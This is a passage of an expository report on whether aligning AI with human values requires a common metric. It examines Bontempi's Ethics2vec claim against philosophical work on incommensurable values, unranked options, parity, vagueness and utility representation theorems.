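# Does aligning machines with human values require a common metric?

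## The claim that alignment needs a common space, and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that act in accordance with human values, goals and preferences. Checking whether a system does so means comparing its behavior with what people value, and researchers disagree about what that comparison requires. In *Ethics2vec* (2025), Gianluca Bontempi, a machine learning researcher at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, holds that people can align a machine's values with their own only if they first set up "a common space where a metric can be defined". A metric is a measure of distance. On this view, human values and a machine's values have to be points in the same space before anybody can call the machine aligned.

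Bontempi's example is a medical system that prescribes treatment to a cancer patient. The treatment has a price, but few people would state the value of the patient's life in euros, so he asks how the system could weigh the price against the life. He thinks any system that prescribes in some cases and not in others has already weighed them, whether or not its designers thought about it. His method, Ethics2vec, turns a system's decisions into a list of numbers from which a user can estimate the weights.

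Many philosophers hold that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If they and Bontempi are both right, alignment looks impossible. Bontempi responds by constructing the missing common space. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) instead treats the lack of a common measure as one of three reasons that training a system toward any fixed formal target will not keep it aligned as its capabilities grow.

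### The argument in three premises

Bontempi states his claim in one sentence and moves on to his method, so the reader has to supply the argument. A fair reconstruction is this:

1. To call a strategy aligned is to compare it with human values.
2. Comparing requires measuring on a common scale.
3. A common scale requires a space with a metric.

It follows that alignment requires a space with a metric. Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

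Premise 1 is false if a system can count as aligned without any comparison between its strategy and human values. Obeying a rule may be such a case. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes a system aligned with values as one that does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. It also gives the example of using an innocent person as a scapegoat to avert violence, which could be wrong even when it serves the collective interest. A machine that never does this obeys a prohibition, and we can tell that it does without placing the two in a space. A defender of the premise will reply that checking conduct against a rule is also a comparison, with two possible results. Spizzirri suggests that there may be no fixed target for a system to match, and that what matters may be how it keeps developing its values under social pressure and in response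 to consequences. Even then, we would want some way to tell good development from bad.

A clear case of comparison without measurement would refute premise 2. One possible case is the square, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) uses as an illustration. A square's diagonal is longer than its side, but no unit of length, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. The ancient Greeks, who did not recognise irrational numbers, could therefore rank the two lengths but could not say how much longer the diagonal was. The case is imperfect because mathematicians now measure both lengths with real numbers. Closer to AI, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) treats values as criteria of choice that are clear enough for people to judge a language model's behaviour by them. One such criterion is whether an answer helps a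 person find actions that affirm their autonomy. Someone might judge that one answer does this better than another without having a number in mind. Bontempi himself lists "outranking methods", which compare options two at a time, among the tools of decision analysis.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what counts as a scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the operations used to create them. In his classification, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, mineral hardness is ordinal, meaning it gives only an order, while Celsius temperature is an interval scale, on which distances are also meaningful. Diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches calcite, which ranks all three by hardness but does not show which gap is larger. If an order of that kind is enough for comparing a machine's choices with people's, a common scale does not require a metric. A common space may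 not require one either. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that people and machines must understand the world through the same concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values. A shared set of concepts is a kind of common space, and it need not contain any distances.

The argument depends largely on what "compare" means. If comparing a strategy with human values means checking whether it fits them, premise 1 is hard to deny, but premise 2 becomes doubtful, because a yes-or-no check needs no scale. If it means saying how far the strategy falls short of those values, premise 2 is much more plausible, but premise 1 becomes doubtful, since people may be able to call a system aligned without being able to say how aligned it is. Bontempi's argument supports its conclusion only if both premises are true under the same meaning of "compare".

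### Distances

A *metric* assigns a distance d(x, y) to every pair of things in a set, under four conditions. The distance is never negative. It is zero only when x and y are the same thing. It is the same in both directions, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). Going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly, so d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which is called the triangle inequality. The straight-line distance between two towns is a metric, but walking time in the hills is not, because walking up takes longer than walking down.

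A *pseudometric* is like a metric except that different things can have distance zero between them. For example, if an engineer measures the distance between two self-driving cars by the difference in their accident rates, two cars that drive quite differently but crash equally often have distance zero.

These conditions are easy to meet. For any collection of things, a distance of 1 between any two different things and 0 from each thing to itself satisfies all four. Bontempi's claim would therefore be trivial if it required only that a metric can be defined. He must mean a metric on which a smaller distance indicates that a machine's values are closer to people's. Such a metric is much harder to construct. *Ethics2vec* plots automatic agents as points in a diagram but contains no formula for the distance between them. A distance alone also does not show the direction of an error, since a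 car that is too timid and one that is too reckless may be equally far from what passengers want.

Machine-learning researchers also use "metric" more loosely, for any number that scores performance. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, said that value alignment lacked good metrics and that people seemed to understand it mostly by intuition. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) proposed a "degree of alignment metric", which scores how well a set of norms promotes a set of human values. Such a score need not be a distance, and on the loose reading Bontempi's claim means only that someone has to score alignment somehow. From here on, this report uses "metric" only in the strict sense.

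### Preferences and the numbers assigned to them

Bontempi mentions the choice between means of transport, which differ in cost, travel time and carbon emissions. A traveller might prefer the coach to the train and the train to the plane. This ranking is a *preference order*, a record of which options an agent prefers to others and which the agent is indifferent between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats these two relations, "better" and "equal in value to", as the fundamental ones.

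*Completeness* is the assumption that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The traveller's preferences are complete if this holds for each pair of options among coach, train and plane. *Transitivity* is the assumption that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. A traveller violates transitivity if they rank coach above train and train above plane, but pick the plane over the coach.

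A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) gives the example of a consumer who picks 3 apples and 4 oranges when 5 apples and 2 oranges are equally affordable. The first bundle must then get the higher number, but the two numbers could be 2 and 1 or 1,000 and 1. The numbers only represent the preference, which is basic, and do not measure any inner sensation.

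A *reward function* assigns numbers to states, actions or answers, and engineers train a learning system to maximise those numbers. A chess program might get 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A reward function looks similar to a utility function, which describes somebody's preferences, but it is an input to training and may match nobody's preferences. Bontempi mostly writes about losses and costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

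A *policy* is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation, such as "brake whenever the estimated chance of a pedestrian ahead exceeds 5 per cent". Bontempi's "decision-making strategy" and "control law" mean the same thing, and so does "strategy" in premise 1.

*Scalarisation* reduces several criteria to one number, usually by a weighted sum. For example, the table compares three journeys, with invented figures, for a traveller who values each minute at 20 cents. The last two columns give the total cost of each journey with carbon dioxide priced at $100 and then $500 a ton.

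| Journey | Price | Minutes | Tons of CO2 | Total at $100 a ton | Total at $500 a ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | $40 | 540 | 0.03 | $151 | $163 |
| Train | $120 | 300 | 0.02 | $182 | $190 |
| Plane | $90 | 180 | 0.20 | $146 | $226 |

At $100 a ton the plane is the cheapest journey overall, and at $500 it is the most expensive, though the journeys themselves haven't changed. The ranking depends on the trade-off weights, that is, on how much of one criterion the traveller gives up for a unit of another. Self-driving cars choose their path in much the same way. Wang describes the standard practice, in which the planning software minimises a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, and engineers set the weights using test scenarios. Nobody claims that these weights express a defensible moral judgement about risk.

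Once the weights are set, every option has a total, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. A weighted sum therefore always yields complete preferences, even where the people whose values it is meant to represent have no preferences.

### Two ideas under one word

Bontempi writes that most human ethical considerations involve "incommensurable" values, a word he defines as "non-measurable and/or incomparable". This definition combines two ideas that are better kept separate.

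Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends calling two values incommensurable when they are non-measurable, meaning that no cardinal scale measures both. A cardinal scale is one with a unit, like a thermometer or a yardstick. If pleasure and fairness are incommensurable, nobody can truly say that fairness is 20 units more valuable than pleasure. Bontempi's transport criteria are at most a mild case. He calls them incommensurable because they come in dollars, minutes and tons, but a traveller who has settled on a dollar value for an hour can already convert the minutes to dollars.

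Incomparability, by contrast, concerns whether options can be ranked. Wang's example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student's preferences were incomplete because he neither preferred one option nor considered them equally good. If he had considered them equally good, any small advantage on one side would have settled the matter.

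Things can be ranked without a unit for the differences between them, as in a list of priorities. Chang remarks that people easily infer the lack of a ranking from the lack of a unit. Only the reverse inference is valid. If two options can't be ranked, they have no common cardinal scale, because their numbers on such a scale would either rank one above the other or make them equal.

Spizzirri's argument needs more than the lack of a unit. It starts from the view of the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin that liberty, equality, mercy and other fundamental values have no common measure, and it concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. But a utility function requires only an order. The conclusion follows if people leave some options without a ranking, and that takes a separate argument. (Chang reads Berlin differently again, as saying that such values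 are incompatible, so that the world cannot fully realise them together.)

In this report, values are "incommensurable" when they share no unit of measurement. Two options are "unranked" when neither is better and they are not equally good. One explanation for this is that the options are "incomparable", meaning that no relation of value holds between them.

Some philosophers say "incommensurable" where this report says "unranked". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Joseph Raz and Wlodek Rabinowicz among them. Wang does the same and calls incommensurability "a relation among options, not among objectives". Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, concede that Chang's usage seems etymologically correct and that there is good reason to distinguish the two ideas. They adopt the broader usage anyway because the field has no standard umbrella term for hard comparisons.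 Bontempi cites their book for the concept, although its subject is unranked options and his transport example is about units. Wang and Brown (2023), in a review of the book, also titled *Value Incommensurability*, note that its contributors disagree even on whether to use the term.

In Bontempi's medical case, too, people can rank the options even if the values at stake are incommensurable. A life and a sum of money may well be incommensurable, but if a cheap drug would cure the patient, nearly everyone ranks prescribing it above withholding it, and they need no exchange rate to do so. If the drug is very expensive and would add a few bad weeks to the patient's life, some people will find neither choice better and will also deny that the two are equally good. For those people, the options are unranked.

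## Values without a common unit and options without a ranking

Bontempi's second premise was that comparing things requires measuring them on a common scale. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on incommensurability, Chang argues that people can rank options whose values share no unit. If that is right, the premise is false. It is harder to say whether some options have no ranking at all and, if so, why.

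### Ranking without a unit

Chang argues that the difference between composing and painting doesn't rule out comparing Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, though someone who thinks the comparison hopeless will probably give that difference as the reason. Chang imagines a very bad painter, Talentlessi, whose paintings have the same kinds of merit as Michelangelo's, such as technical skill, but only in tiny amounts. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi. If the difference between music and painting ruled out comparing Mozart with Michelangelo, it would also rule out comparing him with Talentlessi.

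Chang calls this a "nominal-notable" comparison because it sets an exceptionally poor example of one value against an exceptionally fine example of another. She thinks it plausible that any two values can be compared this way. The comparison requires neither a unit of creativity nor a measure of how far ahead Mozart is. The argument shows that if Mozart and Michelangelo can't be ranked, the mere difference between their arts can't be the reason, though it doesn't show that they have a ranking.

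Chang holds that every comparison is made in some respect, which she calls the covering value. Chalk and cheese seem impossible to compare until we specify one, such as their merit as housewarming gifts. A covering value can combine several merits, so an option can be better on one of them and still worse overall. Taking the train to work avoids motorway traffic, but if the train never runs on time, driving is clearly more relaxing. Reducing everything to a single value, such as pleasure, would not guarantee a ranking. Lying in the sun and hearing long-awaited good news are pleasures of different quality, and Chang thinks such differences could in principle leave two pleasures unranked.

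Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, denies that values can be comparable without being commensurable. If he is right, Bontempi's second premise is safe, because any ranking would already be evidence of a common scale. Reiff examines two ways people might rank values without such a scale. The first is lexical priority, under which a lesser value counts only once a greater one has been fully satisfied. John Rawls, for example, puts basic liberties first, then equality of opportunity, then social and economic equality. Reiff asks how anyone could arrive at such an order without first placing the values on a common scale. He also doubts that people believe in it, since most would accept some trade-offs in extreme situations. The second way is to call one thing infinitely more valuable than another, as parents might say of their children and money. Reiff asks, "Valuable in terms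 of what?" He concludes that any answer must name a reference value by which both things can be measured.

His question is a good one, and Chang would accept it, since a covering value would answer it. But a covering value need not have a unit. People can compare minerals by hardness, for instance, though hardness gives only an order. If Reiff counts an order as a common scale, he and Chang disagree mainly about terminology. Bontempi's second premise is then true, but his third, that a common scale requires a metric, is false.

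Reiff does want more than an order. He argues that morality as most people know it depends on some harms being impossible to compensate for, and he thinks a common scale would always allow some package of other goods to make up for a loss. An order alone doesn't guarantee this, because what was lost might rank above every package available.

### The small-improvement argument

Sartre's student, torn between the Free French and his mother, is the standard illustration of options without a ranking. The argument that he had none is called the small-improvement argument. Suppose that a friend offers to train him before he leaves, so that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French. The argument then runs:

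1. Joining is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Joining with the training is better than joining without it.
3. Joining with the training is not better than staying.
4. Therefore joining and staying are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because, if joining and staying were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. Joining with the training is better than joining, so it would also be better than staying, which contradicts premise 3. Likewise, if joining and staying both score 10 and the training raises joining to 10.1, joining with the training scores higher than staying. A single score for each option therefore cannot represent a student who remains torn.

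Premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 3 relies on an intuition that the student would go on hesitating after an improvement he notices and understands. If the improvement were too small to notice, his hesitation would prove nothing. The argument needs only one noticeable improvement that fails to settle the matter, so a larger one could still settle it. He would presumably go if his joining would end the war in a week.

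Wang applies the argument to preferences, so premise 1 is that the student prefers neither option. Chang applies it to value, so premise 1 is that neither option is better. People are usually reliable, though not infallible, about their own preferences. They are much less reliable about what is better, so most criticism of the argument is of the value version. The preference version is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a hint of it from the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 and a full statement from R. Duncan Luce in 1958, who credited it to Howard Raiffa.

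### Four explanations

Joseph Raz's explanation is that the options are incomparable. His example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. On this view, even an ordinal scale cannot include both careers, although someone could still rank the legal careers separately from the musical ones. Raz thinks that either choice is rational because good reasons support each career and neither set defeats the other. Reiff objects that this makes the choice look like one between equally good options. People do not much mind which of two equally good options they get, but they may mind very much whether they become a lawyer or a clarinettist.

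Chang thinks philosophers have overlooked a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She calls it *parity*, and two things related in this way are "on a par". To argue for it, she imagines a series of painters from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each very slightly more creative than the last. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and a tiny gain in creativity can't turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. So Mozart is comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. But neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative, so they must be related in some other way.

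The weak point of this argument is the step from one painter to the next. Similar reasoning says that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, which leads to a heap with no grains. Several philosophers have questioned Chang's argument, and it would be risky to accept parity on that basis alone. But parity has an attraction that incomparability lacks. Chang holds that a choice between two options needs a comparison to justify it. For instance, the judge of a piano competition can't defend giving Anastice the prize if nothing is true about how her talent compares with Beatrice's. If the two are on a par, a comparison exists, and the judge may be justified in choosing either.

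Parity does not restore a scale, because things on a par can't simply be given the same number. Suppose Michelangelo is on a par with Mozart, and a slightly more creative Michelangelo would be too. If being on a par meant having equal scores, all three would have the same score, although one Michelangelo is more creative than the other. Derek Parfit proposed the related idea that some comparisons are imprecise. In Chang's account of it, a poet might be better than a historian by a rough range of amounts rather than an exact amount, which would at least be a kind of measurement.

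John Broome attributes this to vagueness. He fixes one option as a standard and lines up versions of the other from worst to best. If the standard is staying with the mother, the line might run from joining as a kitchen hand to joining as an indispensable commander. Staying is better than the versions at the bottom of the line and worse than those at the top. There is a zone between them where neither option seems better. If only one version fell in that zone, it would be exactly as good as staying, but the small-improvement argument suggests that the zone is wider. Raz would say that inside the zone it is false that joining is better. Broome says that it is neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

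Broome argues against Raz's reading with what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Suppose Raz is right about the zone but its upper edge is blurred, as one would expect with a vague word like "better". For a way of joining on that edge, it is false that staying is better, while the claim that joining is better is neither true nor false, and therefore not false. The principle then implies that joining in this way is better than staying, which contradicts the assumption that it lies on a blurred edge. A zone of Raz's kind would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, and "better" is too vague to have them.

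Philosophers have offered many counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that they make Broome's argument less convincing. The vagueness explanation can still hold without that argument. Everyone already accepts that words are vague, so its defenders can say that we need no further relation of value. The explanation also answers the small-improvement argument, which, as *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out, does not distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. Premise 1, that joining is neither better nor worse, isn't true if the matter is vague. For measurement, vagueness means too many scales, because each way of making "better" precise produces a complete ranking and the meaning of the word does not select one of them.

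Epistemicists hold that one of the student's two options is better, or they are exactly equal, and that he finds the choice hard because he doesn't know which. Wang, who calls this a minority position, replies that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the student lacks information about the consequences, but a weaker one to someone who thinks he doesn't know how the consequences weigh against each other. An epistemicist about vagueness can say that baldness begins at an exact number of hairs, though nobody can discover it, and that "better" has a hidden boundary of the same sort. If so, a complete ranking exists and a utility function could represent it. But nobody could check the numbers, so we couldn't tell a machine that assigned the right ones from one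 that guessed.

A recent argument from language would rule out two of the four explanations, incomparability and parity, and leave vagueness and ignorance. In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) claim that all comparative expressions in natural language obey one principle. If two things are each at least as tall as themselves, then one of them is at least as tall as the other, and the same goes for "creative", "good" and every other such word. Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) replies to one group of Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's arguments, which starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good.

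In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer a counterexample from an imaginary society in which people stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Two cousins are then unranked, although nothing about the case is vague and nobody is ignorant of anything. They allow that the principle may be true of actual languages. Their example suggests that the principle would then be a fact about those languages, and that a theory of value could use a comparative that works differently.

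### Several permissible orderings

Hájek and Rabinowicz model unranked options by starting from the weights that people give to different criteria. Often more than one weighting is reasonable, and each produces its own ranking. They call a ranking permissible unless a person ought not to have it. A is better than B if every permissible ranking puts A above B, and the two are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them. If the permissible rankings differ on how A and B compare, A and B are unranked.

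Wang mentions a choice between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which costs less. To use invented marks, suppose a traveller gives Barcelona 9 out of 10 for architecture and 5 for affordability, and gives Lisbon 5 and 8. A hotel discount would raise Lisbon's affordability to 8.5. The table shows the weighted totals under five weightings, all of which we assume are reasonable.

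| Weight on architecture | Barcelona | Lisbon | Lisbon with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2 | 7.1 | 7.45 |
| 40% | 6.6 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 60% | 7.4 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 7.8 | 5.9 | 6.05 |

Lisbon beats Barcelona in two rows and loses in three, so the cities are unranked. The discount improves Lisbon in every row, so Lisbon with the discount is better than Lisbon without it. But it still loses to Barcelona in the same three rows, so it isn't better than Barcelona. These are the premises of the small-improvement argument, and the table satisfies all of them although each row is an ordinary weighted sum. (If a utility function replaces each row, the table becomes a set of utility functions, a common way to represent incomplete preferences.)

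The model also allows for degrees. If Lisbon's architecture deserved only a 3, Barcelona would win four rows out of five. If it deserved a 1, Barcelona would win all five and be better outright. Hájek and Rabinowicz call one option "almost better" than another when nearly all permissible rankings favour it. They think this fits how people hesitate. Most of us have no idea whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Favouring Einstein is easier when the rival is Chopin, easier still when it is Schumann, and when it is Salieri, Einstein is clearly the greater.

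These degrees shouldn't be treated as measurements, because they depend on which rows the table includes. If we add a sixth row with a weight of 20 per cent on architecture, Lisbon wins that row and Barcelona's lead of three to two becomes a draw, although the cities haven't changed. The original five rows contain only two distinct orderings of the three holidays, so counting rows already gives one ordering more influence than the other. Hájek and Rabinowicz permit such unequal influence. They acknowledge that they choose the influence of each ordering to fit the value judgments they already accept, and they say that the exact numbers don't matter. A degree of this kind can summarise somebody's judgments but can't independently check them.

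"Almost better" also fails to be transitive, as their example of music shows. Some people spend their lives listening to Bach, a larger number to Strauss, a still larger number to Kenny G and a huge number to the local army band. Everyone agrees that the music gets worse at each step, and that a larger audience can make up for slightly worse music unless the step crosses the line between music and muzak. One permissible ordering places that line after Bach, another after Strauss and another after Kenny G. At each step, two of the three orderings rank the larger audience higher, but all three rank the Bach listeners above the army band's because each places the line somewhere between them. If two-thirds counts as "almost all", each step is almost an improvement, yet the last outcome is worse than the first. With more steps, the majority at each one can be made arbitrarily close to unanimous.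 A system that treated "almost better" as "better" could take every step and finish with an outcome that no permissible ordering ranks above the one it started from.

Hájek and Rabinowicz built the model to address a problem in population ethics, the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the model a step forward but argue that it avoids that conclusion only with serious drawbacks. Their criticism does not affect the choice between cities, where the model only has to represent differences among reasonable weightings.

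For that purpose, the model suits several of the explanations. Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either. Someone who favours vagueness can read the rows of the table as different ways of making "better" precise, and an epistemicist can say that one row is correct and we don't know which. Raz's incomparability is harder to fit if it means that no relation of value holds at all, because then no permissible ordering would rank the two options, and every ordering in the table ranks them. Hájek and Rabinowicz think such cases clearly arise between things of different categories, such as a person and a state of affairs, but are less sure that they arise within one category.

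### Experiments on missing preferences

Sartre's student is a single case, and philosophers describe his state of mind for him. Experiments with ordinary people face a difficulty that Savage discussed in 1954, according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009). A person who has no preference between two options and a person who is indifferent between them may behave identically, since each will pick one if asked. Forced choices, which developers use to collect much of the preference data for training language models, hide this difference completely. Savage worked with the relation "is not preferred to", which covers both people. *Constructive Decision Theory* adds that a comparison may also stay unresolved because the options are obscure or because working out the answer takes too much time or effort. An experiment therefore has to distinguish a missing preference from both indifference and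 uncertainty.

Some of the evidence for incomplete preferences comes from asking people the same thing in two ways. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), a review, describes an experiment in which 48 per cent of 104 people selected a particular option when asked to choose between two. The experiment also used a matching procedure, in which people fill in a missing figure to make the two options equally good, and the experimenter infers from that figure which one they prefer. Under matching, only 12 per cent of 170 people favoured the same option. If people had complete preferences and simply reported them, the two shares should have been close, but they differed by 36 percentage points.

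The result is still weak evidence for missing preferences. It compares groups, so it does not identify any one person who lacked a ranking. Choosing might also draw attention to one feature of the options and matching to another, so people could have a definite but different preference in each task. Anyone who wants to keep completeness can restrict the theory to a single procedure, as Luce did when he said he was studying preferences in choice and not in judgment.

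Other experimenters let people pay to avoid choosing. In a 2006 working paper, Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed that people reveal a missing preference whenever they pay a small amount to postpone a decision. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because picking either option at once is just as good and costs nothing. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes a more recent experiment of this type, in which subjects faced 75 decisions, each between two or more lotteries. At the end, the experimenters drew one decision at random and played out the lottery the subject had chosen. Subjects received the prize plus a flat payment of 5 euros or pounds, minus 0.5 if they had deferred that decision.

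The fee makes indifference an unlikely reason for deferring, but it is a smaller deterrent than it first appears. Only one decision in 75 counts, so each deferral costs two-thirds of a cent on average. Someone with perfectly good preferences who finds it tiring to work them out might pay that to stop thinking about a decision that will probably never matter. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's design has a different weakness. It left a week between the deferral and the final choice, and a person might pay for that time to learn more or think it over. The 2024 design has no such delay, which removes one kind of uncertainty as an explanation, but the effort of deciding could still explain why people defer.

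A more direct approach is to let people express indifference. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), each subject starts with a sum of money and may choose more than one item from a menu. A subject who chooses every item gets one of them at random and keeps the whole sum. Declaring indifference therefore costs nothing, so an indifferent subject has no reason to hide it, but also no reason to declare it, since naming a single item would be just as good. Free multiple choice and paid deferral work better together, because indifferent people can then choose several items for free and leave paid deferral to people who cannot rank the items.

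Lotteries are also very different from a mother or a war. An experiment by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes closer. They sorted options into commodities, which people ordinarily buy and sell; currencies, which stand in for commodities; and "noncommodities" such as friendship, which people can't transfer or which lose value when traded. Participants tended to choose the noncommodities, and they found the choice between a noncommodity and a currency easiest. Beattie and Barlas concluded that people follow a rule here rather than calculate a trade-off. If so, a refusal to exchange friendship for money suggests that people can choose without an exchange rate. It is poor evidence that they lack a ranking, because people who refuse know which option to take.

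None of these designs can show which of the four explanations is right. A student who pays to defer might face incomparable options or options on a par, or he might be stuck because "better" is vague or because he doesn't know the answer. On Wang's account, reaching a decision later would not show that ignorance had been the problem, because people often resolve hard choices by deliberating until they form a new preference, and they can do this without learning anything.

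## When preferences can be written as numbers

No single set of scores fits Sartre's student, because scores rank every pair of options and he does not. Most people do rank most of their options, and economists routinely write such rankings as numbers. They rely on *representation theorems*, which are proofs that if a person's preferences have certain properties, at least one utility function fits them. Most of these theorems also specify which other functions fit equally well. This determines what the numbers mean, because any difference between two functions that fit the same preferences is not a fact about the person.

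### Numbers that only give an order

If a person's options can be listed one by one, even in an endless list, then completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function. One way to construct it is to give the options, in any order, weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The utility of an option is the sum of the weights of all the options the person considers worse. If a traveller prefers the coach to the train, then by transitivity everything worse than the train is also worse than the coach. The coach's utility therefore includes every weight counted for the train, plus the weight of the train itself, so it is higher.

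Without completeness, the recipe still gives a preferred option a higher number. But it also orders options that the person hasn't ranked against each other, so a higher number no longer necessarily means that the person prefers that option.

Nobody can list all the options when they vary continuously, as amounts of time or levels of risk do. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a utility function still exists if preferences are also continuous. Continuity means that if a traveller prefers one journey to another, very small changes to either journey don't reverse the preference. As Leonetti (2022) notes in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, the theorem also sets conditions on the collection of options, and ordinary quantities like money and time meet them.

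Utilities of this kind are ordinal, like hardness numbers on the Mohs scale for minerals. If a traveller prefers coach to train and train to plane, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do 9, 4 and 1. The gaps are equal in the first set and unequal in the second, so the numbers don't show whether the traveller's preference for coach over train is stronger than the preference for train over plane.

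A machine that learns from rankings has the same limitation. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulated a person with a hidden utility curve and gave a learning program 30 of that person's preferences between pairs of options. The learned curve produced the same preferences as the hidden one but had different values. More comparisons of this kind would not have removed the difference, because they contain no information about it.

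### Numbers that measure differences

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to get more than a ranking from preferences. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate. We assign the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. We then offer the person a choice between a banana and a gamble that gives an apple with probability *p* and chocolate otherwise. If the person is indifferent when *p* is 0.8, the banana has a utility of 0.8.

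This works only if preferences meet four conditions, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The first two, completeness and transitivity, must now hold for gambles as well as for fruit. *Independence* means that adding the same alternative to both sides of a choice doesn't change the preference. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same flip with a banana in place of the apple. *Continuity* means that a break-even probability like 0.8 always exists. It is closely related to the *Archimedean condition*, under which no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

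If the four conditions hold, there is a utility function under which the value of a gamble is its expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. All such functions differ only in their unit and zero point, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. If *u* is one of them, every other has the form *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive.

Ratios of differences are therefore meaningful. The gap between the banana and the chocolate is four times the gap between the apple and the banana, whichever function we use. But we can't say the apple is 1.25 times as good as the banana, because that ratio depends on assigning the chocolate a value of zero. Bowling and colleagues show how to compare differences without numbers. A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D if the person is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C.

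This gives Bontempi's third premise some support. For anyone who meets the four conditions, the difference in utility between two options is a distance, and only its unit is arbitrary. (It is a pseudometric, since two different options can be equally good.) An ordinal utility function doesn't provide such a distance. But the conditions are demanding, because the person must have preferences between all possible gambles, including ones that nobody will ever offer, with lives and friendships at stake.

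It is also unclear what the distance measures. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. On that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, 5 lies more than halfway from 0 to 11. The last few units may matter less to the person than the first few, or each unit may matter equally and the person may dislike risk. The preferences are the same in both cases, so they don't show which explanation is right.

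### An order that no numbers fit

Rawls's ordering of liberty before opportunity is an example of lexical, or lexicographic, priority. A carmaker might likewise rank designs by safety and use comfort only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. If safety and comfort can each be any real number, this ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent it.

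To prove this, suppose that some function *u* did fit. At each safety level *s*, the carmaker prefers a design with comfort 1 to one with comfort 0, so *u*(*s*, 1) is greater than *u*(*s*, 0). There is a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers) between any two different real numbers, so we can pick one between *u*(*s*, 0) and *u*(*s*, 1) and call it *q*(*s*).

Now take a higher safety level *t*. The carmaker prefers even the uncomfortable design at *t* to the comfortable one at *s*. It follows that

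*q*(*t*) > *u*(*t*, 0) > *u*(*s*, 1) > *q*(*s*).

Each safety level therefore has its own rational number. But there aren't enough rational numbers for this, because they can all be put in a list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers. So *u* cannot exist.

The proof works only if safety levels form a continuous range. If safety came in whole stars from 0 to 5 and comfort ran from 0 to 1, twice the number of stars plus the comfort score would fit the ranking. The counterexample is more serious when the options include gambles, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1 even when there are only a few outcomes. Without gambles, it may seem unimportant in practice, since computers store only finitely many numbers.

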